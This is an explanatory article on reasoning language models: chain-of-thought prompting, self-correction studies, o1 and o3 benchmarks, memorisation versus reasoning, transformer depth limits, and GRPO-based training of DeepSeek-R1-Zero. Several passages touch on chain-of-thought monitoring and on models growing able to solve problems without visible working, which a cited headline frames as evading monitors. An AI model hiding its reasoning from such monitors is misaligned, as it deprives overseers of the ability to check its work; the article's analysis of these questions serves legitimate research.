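# Reasoning models: how they are trained to check and correct their own work, and how to tell reasoning from memorisation

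## What reasoning models are and what counts as memorisation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long solution, check it and revise it before giving an answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. Reasoning models do much better than earlier language models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, but researchers disagree about why. A correct answer alone does not show whether the model worked the problem out or had been trained on the same problem, or thousands like it.

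### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. Writing a paragraph takes a hundred or more runs. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model answers.

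Training begins with pre-training, in which developers feed the model a vast amount of text, most of it from the internet, and adjust the parameters so that the actual next token receives a higher probability. This stage takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips and is meant to give the model general background knowledge, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training on tasks. Most models then go through fine-tuning, a shorter stage that fits them to their intended use. The concern about memorisation starts with pre-training, because text on this scale can include questions that researchers later use as tests.

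A model can answer a question directly or first write out some working, called a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Answering directly, the model gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it subtracted 20 from 23 to get 3, then added 6 to get the correct answer, 9. In theory, writing out steps should help because a single run of the model passes through a fixed number of stages, while some problems need a number of steps that can't be known in advance. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that writing avoids this limit because each intermediate result becomes part of the next run's input.

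Reasoning models learn to produce long chains of thought mainly through reinforcement learning. In pre-training a model learns to imitate existing text, whereas in reinforcement learning it makes its own attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward can be as simple as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so nobody has to write a worked solution. If attempts that recheck a doubtful step reach the right answer more often, rechecking can become more common without anyone explicitly asking for it.

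### From prompting to o1 and o3

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples before the question, and the model wrote out its working in the same way, without any extra training. This helped only models of around 100 billion parameters, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical working. In May 2022 another group showed that telling a model to think step by step could have a similar effect. On the day o1 was released, the software developer Simon Willison suggested thinking of o1 as an extension of step-by-step prompting (Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*).

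Finding mistakes in one's own working is a further skill, and in 2023 the evidence suggested that language models lacked it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked several models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review, without telling them whether the first answer was right. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 scored 95.5% at first, 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9% to 74.7%, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-4-Turbo was tested with three wordings of the review request and never scored higher than it had at first.

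Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of loop. Huang and colleagues attributed those gains to the use of an answer key to stop the loop as soon as an answer was correct, which meant that a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the problems, and when it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. In one problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, priced at four for $5, and GPT-3.5 correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake. Huang and colleagues concluded that language models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning".

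The GPT-4 figures come from a random sample of 200 questions, so its 6.5-point drop is a net loss of 13 correct answers. Still, every model scored lower after two rounds of review than before, on every benchmark in the study. The study tested general-purpose chat models using prompting alone, and the "Yet" in the title left open the possibility that training could change the result.

OpenAI changed its training method for o1 and released an early version, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company wrote that through reinforcement learning o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", to break hard steps into simpler ones, and to try a different approach when the current one is failing. If so, o1 had acquired the ability that Huang and colleagues could not find a year earlier. OpenAI illustrated the claim with sample chains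 of thought from o1-preview but did not report how often corrections turned wrong answers into right ones, so the claim rests largely on the company's word.

On the 2024 AIME, a contest for top American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, and more when OpenAI drew many samples per problem. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model until then, solved 12% (1.8 of 15 problems) according to the main text of the announcement, and 9.3% according to the appendix. The single-attempt score rose from 60.3% for GPT-4o to 94.8% for o1 on MATH, an older set of competition problems, and from 50.6% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for computation while answering, so the comparison is between two ways of answering as well as two models.

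The gains were also uneven. Within GPQA Diamond, the physics score rose by 33 points and the biology score by less than 8. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that relies heavily on knowledge, o1 scored 90.8%, compared with 88.0%. This is roughly what we would expect if o1 had become better at working through steps, and had not just learned more facts. But a score of 88% leaves little room to improve, and extra training on mathematics could have made more types of problem familiar to o1 as well as improving its reasoning.

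Outsiders could not settle the question because OpenAI withheld most of the information they would have needed. In o1's system card, which covers the model's training and safety, OpenAI (2024) named only broad categories of training data, including public web data, paywalled material from partners and datasets built in-house. It did not describe the reward. It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by a model instead. One reason was safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of problems such as manipulation of the user, so it could not train the model to make that text presentable, and it did not want to show users the unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training their own models on the reasoning, and complained that customers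 were paying for tokens they could not read.

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on ARC-AGI, reported the model's results on that benchmark. ARC-AGI is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure adaptation to unfamiliar tasks. An early version of o3 solved 75.7% of 100 puzzles kept off the internet, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, while GPT-4o had reached 5%. OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 released on 16 April 2025 was a different version. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had used ten times more computation than before, both in reinforcement learning and in reasoning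 when answering, and that o3 could search the web and run Python code while reasoning. OpenAI also planned to merge its reasoning models with the GPT series, and has since withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT.

Reasoning systems had "become mainstream" by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the leading models now reason routinely. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also withhold raw chains of thought. Researchers have little more information about what goes into a model than they had with o1. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation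 Models, gives the company no credit for disclosing the size or composition of o3's training data, or the computation used to train it. Much of the published research therefore uses models that outsiders can download and examine, such as DeepSeek-R1 from China.

### Four things a correct answer may rest on

Whether the equation 3x + 4 = 19 is routine or a real problem for a student depends on whether they already know how to solve linear equations. Lithner (2017) makes this point about schoolchildren in *Principles for designing mathematical tasks that enhance imitative and creative reasoning*. The example applies equally well to language models, because a model can arrive at x = 5 in at least four ways.

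One is recall of the exact answer, where the solver has already seen this equation with its solution and repeats it. Nwadike and colleagues use the word memorisation only for this case, the near-exact reproduction of earlier text, and note that it usually works only when the wording has changed little. Some test questions can only be answered by recall. For example, one MMLU item asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a reader who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it.

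A solver that recalls a solution template has stored a fixed series of steps with gaps for the numbers. For an equation like 5x + 2 = 17, the template might be to subtract the second number from the third and divide by the first. This works even if the solver has never seen that equation. Applied blindly to 3x + 4 = 19 − 2x, though, it gives 5, when the right answer is 3. Nwadike and colleagues suggest how a template might form. A model that has seen three grade-school problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after 10,000 of them, solving the next can be a matter of "muscle memory". *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) gathers several studies, including some on rephrased problems and logic puzzles, in which language models tended to rely on such templates.

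Recalling a general method leaves the solver more to work out. The method here is to do the same thing to both sides of the equation until x stands alone. It does not specify what to add or divide by, so the solver must decide that from the equation. The same method works when x appears on both sides or when there are twenty terms.

Finally, the solver may produce a new derivation, a chain of steps that it has not met before in that combination. A child who has never heard of algebra can ask what number plus 4 makes 19, and then what number times three makes 15. The derivation only has to be new to the solver. Lithner adds that the solver must have mathematical reasons for thinking that the steps will work, which excludes lucky guesses.

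| The answer rests on | New problem of a familiar kind | Known problem, altered | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the exact answer | Fails, apart from lucky guesses | Fails, often by giving the old answer | Fails |
| Recall of a solution template | Succeeds if the form is the same | Survives new names and numbers; fails if the change calls for different steps | Fails once the problem needs more steps than the template has |
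| Recall of a general method | Succeeds | Succeeds while the method still applies | Succeeds, with more slips as the steps add up |
| New derivation | Succeeds, and can succeed where no known method applies | Can succeed even if the old method no longer applies | Succeeds, with more slips as the steps add up |

These are tendencies over many problems, and a single answer may mix all four. A mathematician, for example, may quote one theorem from memory and work out the rest. The last column needs care, because a falling score on longer problems does not by itself show that a solver is using a template. A solver that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot catch its errors will complete 100 steps correctly only about 37% of the time. It is also hard to tell a general method from a new derivation by results alone, because the results differ only on problems that no method known to the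 solver can solve. Identifying those problems requires knowing what the solver has already seen.

For a student, that means knowing what the teacher and the textbook covered. Lithner cites a survey of common textbooks from twelve countries, which found that students could solve 79% of the tasks by imitating a given procedure and had to construct a method for only 9%. For a language model, it means knowing the training data, which is not public for o1 and o3.

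### Why recall of a general method is disputed

Lithner classes the use of a recalled algorithm as imitation, because a student can carry it out without understanding the steps, although most people would say that a student who solves a new equation by a method learned in class is reasoning. ARC Prize similarly described earlier language models as stores of millions of small programs that "memorize, fetch, apply". In its view, such a system could reach any level of skill at a task, given enough training data, and still fail at anything new. It considered o3 an advance because o3 could combine stored pieces into a new program while answering, but acknowledged that its account of how o3 did this was speculation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, is more sceptical. He told Quanta Magazine that even recent models perform "approximate retrieval", which is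 something between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence on the other side in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They looked for the training documents that influenced particular answers. Measuring a document's influence exactly would mean removing it, training the model again and seeing what changed, which takes too much computation to be practical. They instead used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates the effect of removing a document without retraining. They ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, for two models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

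The answers to the factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to the mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Instead, the influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, for instance with a formula or a piece of code for finding the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question usually influenced the others. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models solved these problems by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving answers.

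This is good evidence against recall of exact answers, at least for the problems studied. It is weaker evidence against templates, since a model using a fixed recipe for slopes would also draw on the same documents for many questions. The problems were simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations), chosen because the models already got at least 80% of them right. Neither model was a reasoning model like o1.

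Nwadike and colleagues say a solver is reasoning if it chooses each step, and decides when to stop, based on what the earlier steps produced. Using a general method this way counts as reasoning even if the solver learned the method from someone else, but following it as a fixed routine does not. Because the difference may not show in the final answer, they want evaluators to examine the chain of thought. That works only if the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who accepts that reasoning models get better results, told Quanta Magazine that the text they write does not necessarily reflect what happens inside them, and that some of it can be removed.

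## Comparing written-out reasoning with direct answers

A model may not need all of its chain of thought, but there is a mathematical argument that it cannot solve some problems if it writes out no reasoning at all. The argument is based on how much a model can compute between one token and the next.

### Why written steps add computing power

Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. For each new token, information passes up the stack once, and every layer gathers information from earlier tokens and transforms it. A layer can process all the tokens at the same time, but it has to wait for the output of the layer below. A longer question therefore gives the model more work to do in parallel, but no more sequential steps. The number of layers limits those steps, and developers fix that number when they design the model.

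Writing out the reasoning gets round the limit on sequential steps because each new token goes back in at the model's first layer. If one run allows 60 steps in sequence and a calculation needs 300, a model that writes down its progress after each run can finish in five runs.

A model is given five cups in a row, A to E, and a list of twenty swaps, and has to find the final order. The first three swaps exchange positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3. A model that writes out the row after each swap produces C B A D E, then C B E D A, then C E B D A. Each line needs only the line before it and one more swap, so the twentieth is no harder than the first. A model that answers directly has to work out the effect of all twenty swaps in one go. It also has to account for their order, since making the third swap before the second would give C A E D B instead of C E B D A.

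The model could work in parallel, combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This takes five rounds for twenty swaps and ten for a thousand, so a deep network that has learned this method could handle twenty swaps. But longer lists need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of gates that each compute AND, OR or NOT on true-or-false inputs. If a circuit can solve a yes-or-no problem using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, then a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the same problem after writing roughly one token per gate.

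The proof builds a transformer that evaluates a circuit one gate at a time, writing each gate's output as a token. To compute the next gate, the model looks up that gate's two inputs, either in the question or in the text it has already written, and applies the gate to them. The numbers that mark each position in the text store the circuit's wiring.

The theorem assumes that the model stores every number with a fixed precision and rounds after each operation, much as real hardware does. The list of numbers that represents each token may grow, but only with the logarithm of the question's length. The model may also have different parameters for each question length, which no real language model has. The theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

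Without written steps, the same kind of transformer can't even tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. A more powerful version, whose precision grows with the length of the question, can do that but is still expected to fail on the cup problem. In the formal version of that problem, the model has to decide whether a list of rearrangements of five items puts them back in their original order. Li and colleagues proved that the more powerful model can't do this for lists of every length unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, and complexity theorists generally assume they differ. With written steps, even the fixed-precision model can solve the problem, using a number of tokens proportional to the length of the list.

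Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, about ten tokens for a thousand-token question. A chain that grows in proportion to the question adds considerably more. The proof by Li and colleagues suggests that this is because ten yes-or-no tokens have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a single run could in principle try all of them in parallel and gain nothing from writing them down.

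Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed at about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five numbers. With written steps, the networks solved the task well. To test whether the steps helped by giving the networks more information to learn from during training, the researchers trained other networks to predict every intermediate result but did not feed those results back in as text. These networks still did badly. The same kind of training was enough for shallow networks to do well at adding moderately long lists of numbers modulo 7, which a network can do in parallel.

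These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, because writing out the steps helped most where the theory predicts it should. But the researchers designed the chains of thought themselves. A language model has to find useful steps on its own, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The limit on sequential steps also varies between designs. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This allows more steps per token, but there is still a limit if the number of loops has a maximum. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover, 2026, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

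### What a fair comparison needs

To measure how much written reasoning helps a model, a researcher has to give the model the same problems twice, once with reasoning and once with an immediate answer, and keep everything else constant. The researcher also has to report how many tokens each method used, because the same computation could have been used in another way, such as generating many direct answers and taking a vote among them.

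OpenAI's comparison of o1 with GPT-4o does not meet these conditions, because the two models had different training and OpenAI did not report how many tokens o1 used. GPT-4o was also not a clean baseline for direct answers, since chat models of that generation commonly wrote out some working on mathematics problems. It is therefore unknown how much of o1's lead came from longer reasoning.

Two graphs in the same announcement come closer to a fair test. In one, o1's accuracy on AIME problems, with a single attempt at each, rises as the model receives more reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises as the model uses more computation to answer. OpenAI described both improvements as smooth. Both graphs show computation on a logarithmic scale, so steady progress means that each further gain of the same size requires a multiple of the computation already used.

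The second graph is more useful here because it compares o1 with itself. But it covers only one contest, and OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes, so readers can't work out how much compute a given gain took or how close the lowest setting came to a direct answer.

### Reasoning on and off in one model

In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared written-out reasoning with direct answers in three reasoning models that anyone can download: DeepSeek-R1, the smaller QwQ-32B, and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. To get a direct answer, they filled the model's reasoning section with a sentence about answering without further thought, closed the section, and had the model continue from the word "Answer". They took the most common of 64 direct answers to each question, but gave each model only one attempt with reasoning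 on.

The tasks were counting letters in a word (with the question in Chinese), logic puzzles from the KnowLogic set, and the 2024 AIME problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy of direct answers, then the accuracy with reasoning, then the average number of tokens the model wrote when reasoning.

| Task | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting | 55.8% → 99.2% (650 tokens) | 36.8% → 92.6% (790) | 17.3% → 73.3% (1,090) |
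| Logic puzzles | 29.4% → 54.0% (3,590) | 29.7% → 51.6% (6,430) | 24.9% → 27.2% (6,320) |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% → 76.7% (8,850) | 0% → 73.3% (11,880) | 0% → 63.3% (10,800) |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all nine cases, but by very different amounts. On contest mathematics, models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them. Accuracy on letter counting rose nearly as much in some cases, with less than a tenth of the tokens. The smallest model gained 63 points on the AIME but only 2.3 points on the logic puzzles, where it wrote over 6,000 tokens per question. The benefit therefore depends on whether the model can take the right steps, as well as on the type of task.

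The comparison is biased in both directions. Voting over 64 attempts favours the direct answers because it removes some random errors. But developers trained these models to reason at length before answering, so the models had little training in answering immediately. A model trained to answer directly might do better than a reasoning model with its reasoning cut off, so the figures measure how much these particular models depend on their written steps.

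These results also bear on memorisation. The 2024 AIME problems and their answers were public well before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. If R1 had stored the answers, it should have been able to give many of them immediately, but it got one of the 30 problems right. This is good evidence against recall of the exact answers, but it doesn't rule out recall of the solutions. A model could reproduce a worked solution from its training data line by line and still be unable to give the final number without the lines that lead to it.

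### How far direct answers have come

Newer models can do much more without written working. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was tested on about 900 problems, mostly easy ones from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school contests. It solved 45% of them when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Better-known contests would have been a poor test because the model may have memorised the answers. On past AIME problems and similar sets, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right with no working, and its score did not depend on how hard the problems were. This suggests recall, because a model that was calculating would probably do worse on harder problems.

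By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could solve 77% of 897 problems, apparently from the same set, without written working. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 39%. Astra's result comes from *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which tested the model on 37 sets of tasks and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 89% and GPT-5.5 scored 64%. Two years earlier, o1 had needed a long chain of thought to reach 77% on that benchmark.

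The improvement was largest on some of the tasks that seem to need several steps. On a task that involves following a chain of links from one item to the next, GPT-5.5 scored 63%, while Astra made no errors, even on chains of ten links. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, Astra scored 92%, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. But Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5, and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which are number grids with arithmetic constraints. The two models were given different instructions and numbers of attempts, which could explain small differences in their scores, but gains of 40 or 60 points are much too large to explain this way.

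A model's time horizon is the length of problem it gets right half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Astra's estimated time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes, with a very wide margin of error.

Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the sets, which left too few failures to show where its limit lay. The estimate for Astra therefore includes ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, with an assumed score of zero on all of them. On the tests with short answers, this reduced the central estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. The mathematics problems alone give a range of 17 to 41 minutes without any imaginary sets, so that range is easier to trust, though it applies only to mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security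 Institute estimated in December 2026 that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

Some of the progress comes from pre-training. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity were better at solving problems without written working. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They also found that some architectural changes improved direct answering. The post by draganover gives further evidence of the link between perplexity and direct answering. Developers reduce perplexity in every new generation of base models, so direct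 answering is likely to keep improving even if nobody aims for it.

One experiment suggests that at least some of these direct answers involve calculation. When Opus 4.5 received meaningless filler text before answering, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, its score on the contest problems rose from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots, mock Latin and repeating the question worked about as well. It made no difference whether the instructions described the numbers as extra room to work on the problem or as a distraction. For Astra, counting to 500 added 12 points on the mathematics problems. On most of the other tasks, filler changed the score by only a few points, and on one it hurt performance.

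This can be reconciled with the argument for written steps, even though filler text contains no intermediate results. Each filler token gets its own pass through the layers, and later tokens can use what the network computed there, so filler lets a model do more computation in parallel without adding steps in sequence. When Wei and colleagues had a model write dots in place of its working in 2022, it did no better than with a direct answer, and Li and colleagues cited that result in support of their theory. Newer models seem to have learned to use the extra computation, and it is hard to see why it would help if they were only retrieving stored answers.

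The gap between direct answers and written reasoning therefore depends heavily on the model. R1, a model from early 2025, scored 3.3% on the AIME when answering directly, but that score is not a general limit on direct answers. This also makes an immediate correct answer weaker evidence of memorisation than it once was.

### When longer reasoning doesn't help

Reasoning models often keep writing long after they have found the answer. Dang and colleagues recorded where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first reached an answer and where it stopped. When counting letters in Chinese, it had an answer after 245 tokens on average but wrote 1,082, so more than three-quarters of the text came afterwards. On the much harder AIME problems, the share was a little over half.

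Dang and colleagues traced much of this to the model's first guess. In one of their simple examples, R1's direct answer was 2. Its reasoning quickly produced the correct answer, 3, but R1 then kept rechecking it. Across all the questions, the chain of thought was between 21% and 43% longer when the direct answers were further from the final one. Question difficulty is unlikely to explain both the bad guesses and the longer reasoning, because within each task the model took about the same number of tokens to reach the first answer in its reasoning whether its guess had been good or bad.

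Two experiments tested the cause more directly. In the first, the researchers deleted the question from the input as soon as the model reached an answer, leaving only its working. The text after the first answer became 31% to 53% shorter. In the second, they used extra training to change the model's first guesses. Wrong guesses made the later reasoning longer, and right ones made it shorter. Both experiments used the 14-billion-parameter model, so the size of the effect in larger models is less certain.

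Most of the deleted text made little difference to accuracy. With the question removed, accuracy on letter counting fell by about half a point, while scores rose from 27.2% to 29.3% on the logic puzzles and from 63.3% to 66.7% on the AIME, a gain of one problem. These results show that the model could have stopped sooner, but they are only weak evidence that the extra reasoning led it to wrong answers. Finding out whether individual reflections change an answer requires comparing the answer before and after each one.

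Continuing to reason is more clearly harmful in some cases. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes began repeating the same text and never gave a final answer. In letter counting, this happened in 6.6% of cases where the last number it wrote was far from its direct answers, and in 2.8% of the others. The chat models that Huang and colleagues tested in 2023 lost accuracy when they reviewed their answers, although they had no training in long reasoning.

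Longer reasoning may also add little outside mathematics, programming and science. In a test by OpenAI, human trainers compared answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote which. They strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some tasks that mainly involved natural language. The two models also differed in their training, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself made the answers worse.

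Developers have tried to shorten chains of thought by penalising length during training or by stopping the model once it seems confident. Dang and colleagues tested several such methods and found that they reduced the average length, but bad first guesses still led to longer reasoning. A single length limit would not work well either, because one model needed 245 tokens to reach its first answer in letter counting and 4,922 on the logic puzzles. A limit tight enough to prevent waste on the first task would cut off most of the useful work on the second.

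## Training on problems whose answers a program can check

The usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer. The program might compare a number with an answer key or run submitted code against a set of tests. It usually ignores the working, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model derived it soundly, recalled it or guessed it.

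### One training step

A common RLVR algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose a contest problem has the answer 204, and the model writes eight solutions to it. The program reads the final number in each. Two solutions end in 204 and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. GRPO then works out an advantage for each attempt, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

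advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. When rewards can only be 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct attempts. Here that is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58.

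The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the two correct solutions more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the advantages. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even those in mistaken steps of a solution that ends correctly. GRPO limits the change in two ways. It compares the probability of each attempt before and after the update, and stops pushing it further once the ratio passes a set limit. It also penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

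If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens often with very hard problems. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong in 92% of groups. Very easy problems waste computation in the same way. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding these groups and sampling more problems until the batch contains only groups with both right and wrong attempts. Training with this method reached the same performance faster.

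Dividing by the standard deviation gives the largest advantages to rare outcomes. If only one attempt in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, and if only one is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. Some versions of GRPO also divide by the length of each attempt. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then receives a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens does, which can encourage a model to make its wrong answers longer. Longer responses during training may therefore come partly from the algorithm, and are not in themselves evidence of more careful reasoning. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO divides by neither the standard deviation nor the length.

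PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written solution. This prediction is especially hard with long chains of thought, because the model may later reverse what it has written so far. In a test on MATH problems, DeepSeek found that PPO with its usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is that it needs fewer computing resources and is simpler to run.

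### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning that included no worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, with more detail in the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The researchers used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each in its own marked section. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following this format. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, about 5.3 million attempts in total. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, based on an assumed rental price for the chips and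 excluding the base model's pre-training.

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek raised it to 86.7% by taking the most common answer from several attempts. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there.

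Responses also grew steadily longer, to thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. Longer text contains more words of every kind, so this count overstates any change in how the model worked.

In a well-known passage from the middle of training, the model was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides twice and reached an equation in x⁴. Then it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment" for themselves too, and presented it as a sign that the right incentives can produce advanced problem-solving without explicit teaching.

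The passage is weak evidence that the model could correct itself, because it breaks off before the final answer and the new attempt begins with the same step as the old one. Separate tests are needed to show whether such rechecks change answers. The word "wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and attributes a jump in both length and accuracy to that change. Some of the apparently spontaneous growth in reflection may therefore have come from the higher limit.

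R1-Zero had also been trained on many examples of reasoning before its reinforcement learning began. According to the *Nature* version, the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2-Math-7B's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So the gains don't depend on copying o1's style of reasoning or on having seen the test. But Qwen2-Math-7B had also been trained on a lot of human mathematics, which includes examples of people checking their work.

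### Why some starting models improve more

In DeepSeek's first experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their responses grew longer, and did not become noticeably better at AIME problems. DeepSeek concluded that the starting model has to be large enough, but Qwen2-Math-7B improved with only 7 billion parameters, so size is evidently not the only thing that matters.

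Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B from Alibaba and Llama-3.2-3B from Meta. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target number. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores and received the same training, using PPO. After 250 steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

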